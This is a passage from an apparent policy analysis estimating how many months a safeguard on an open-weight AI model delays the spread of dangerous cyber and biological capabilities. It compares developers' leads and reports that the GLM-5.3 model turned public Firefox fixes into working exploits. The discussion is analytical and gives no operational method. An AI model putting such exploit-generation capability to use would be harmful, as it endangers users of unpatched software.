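months gained = min(months until an unprotected equal appears, months until the safeguard fails)

An open-model developer's relevant rivals are other open-model developers, and they are close behind. On Epoch's scale, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 when it came out in December 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it eight weeks later with 148.2, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 ten weeks after that. The margins of error overlap, but the leading open developer seems to be about two months ahead.

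The table assumes that the safeguard keeps working, that the next developer uses no safeguard, and that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months.

| Who publishes the protected model | Months gained, at most |
|---|---|
| The leading closed developer, on the day the model appears | 4 to 7 |
| The same developer, after three months of hosted access only | 1 to 4 |
| The leading open-weight developer | about 2 |
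| A developer whose model only equals existing open ones | 0 |

In the first two rows, society has the same total time to prepare, because the dangerous ability becomes freely available 4–7 months after it first appears, when another developer catches up. A good safeguard therefore lets a closed developer publish early without shortening that time. If the leading open-weight developer uses one, the total rises from 4–7 months to about 6–9 months.

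A much longer delay would require nearly every capable developer to adopt safeguards, and there are some signs of progress toward this in China. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, while it completed safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). By mid-October, Epoch ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, so the delay was short and the model evidently kept its hacking ability.

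The Chinese government could require more. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi called in a July speech for both more openness and AI that remains secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

### Using the time

For software, if each round of finding flaws, telling the affected companies and waiting for them to act took 90 days, as with SHA-1, four to seven months would allow one or two rounds. Defenders could also deliver fixes to users faster. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users, so any delay between publishing a fix and delivering it now gives attackers time to exploit the flaw.

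Organisations that can't update quickly will benefit less. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of open release who points out that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, can't change its tactics in a week.

Preparing for outbreaks takes longer, but parts of the work could fit into a few months. For instance, *Thoughts on open source AI* suggests that governments could shut down DNA manufacturers that refuse to check their orders. But two extra months from one developer's safeguard would hardly help with a new vaccine unless work on the vaccine had already started. So for biology, either the safeguard has to last much longer or most developers have to use one.

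Someone also has to decide when society is ready, and specialists may disagree. Özcan and colleagues compare a US National Academies report on AI and biological weapons with one from the RAND Corporation. Both found that building a weapon with current systems still takes substantial expertise, but they looked at different kinds of AI and differed widely on how urgent the danger was. Özcan and colleagues suggest giving AI safety institutes permanent scientific advisers, like the board that assesses new technology for the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

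There is no guarantee that anyone will use the time well. In June 2026, leaders from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. A safety case that relies on society's defences should therefore count only those in place on the day of release.
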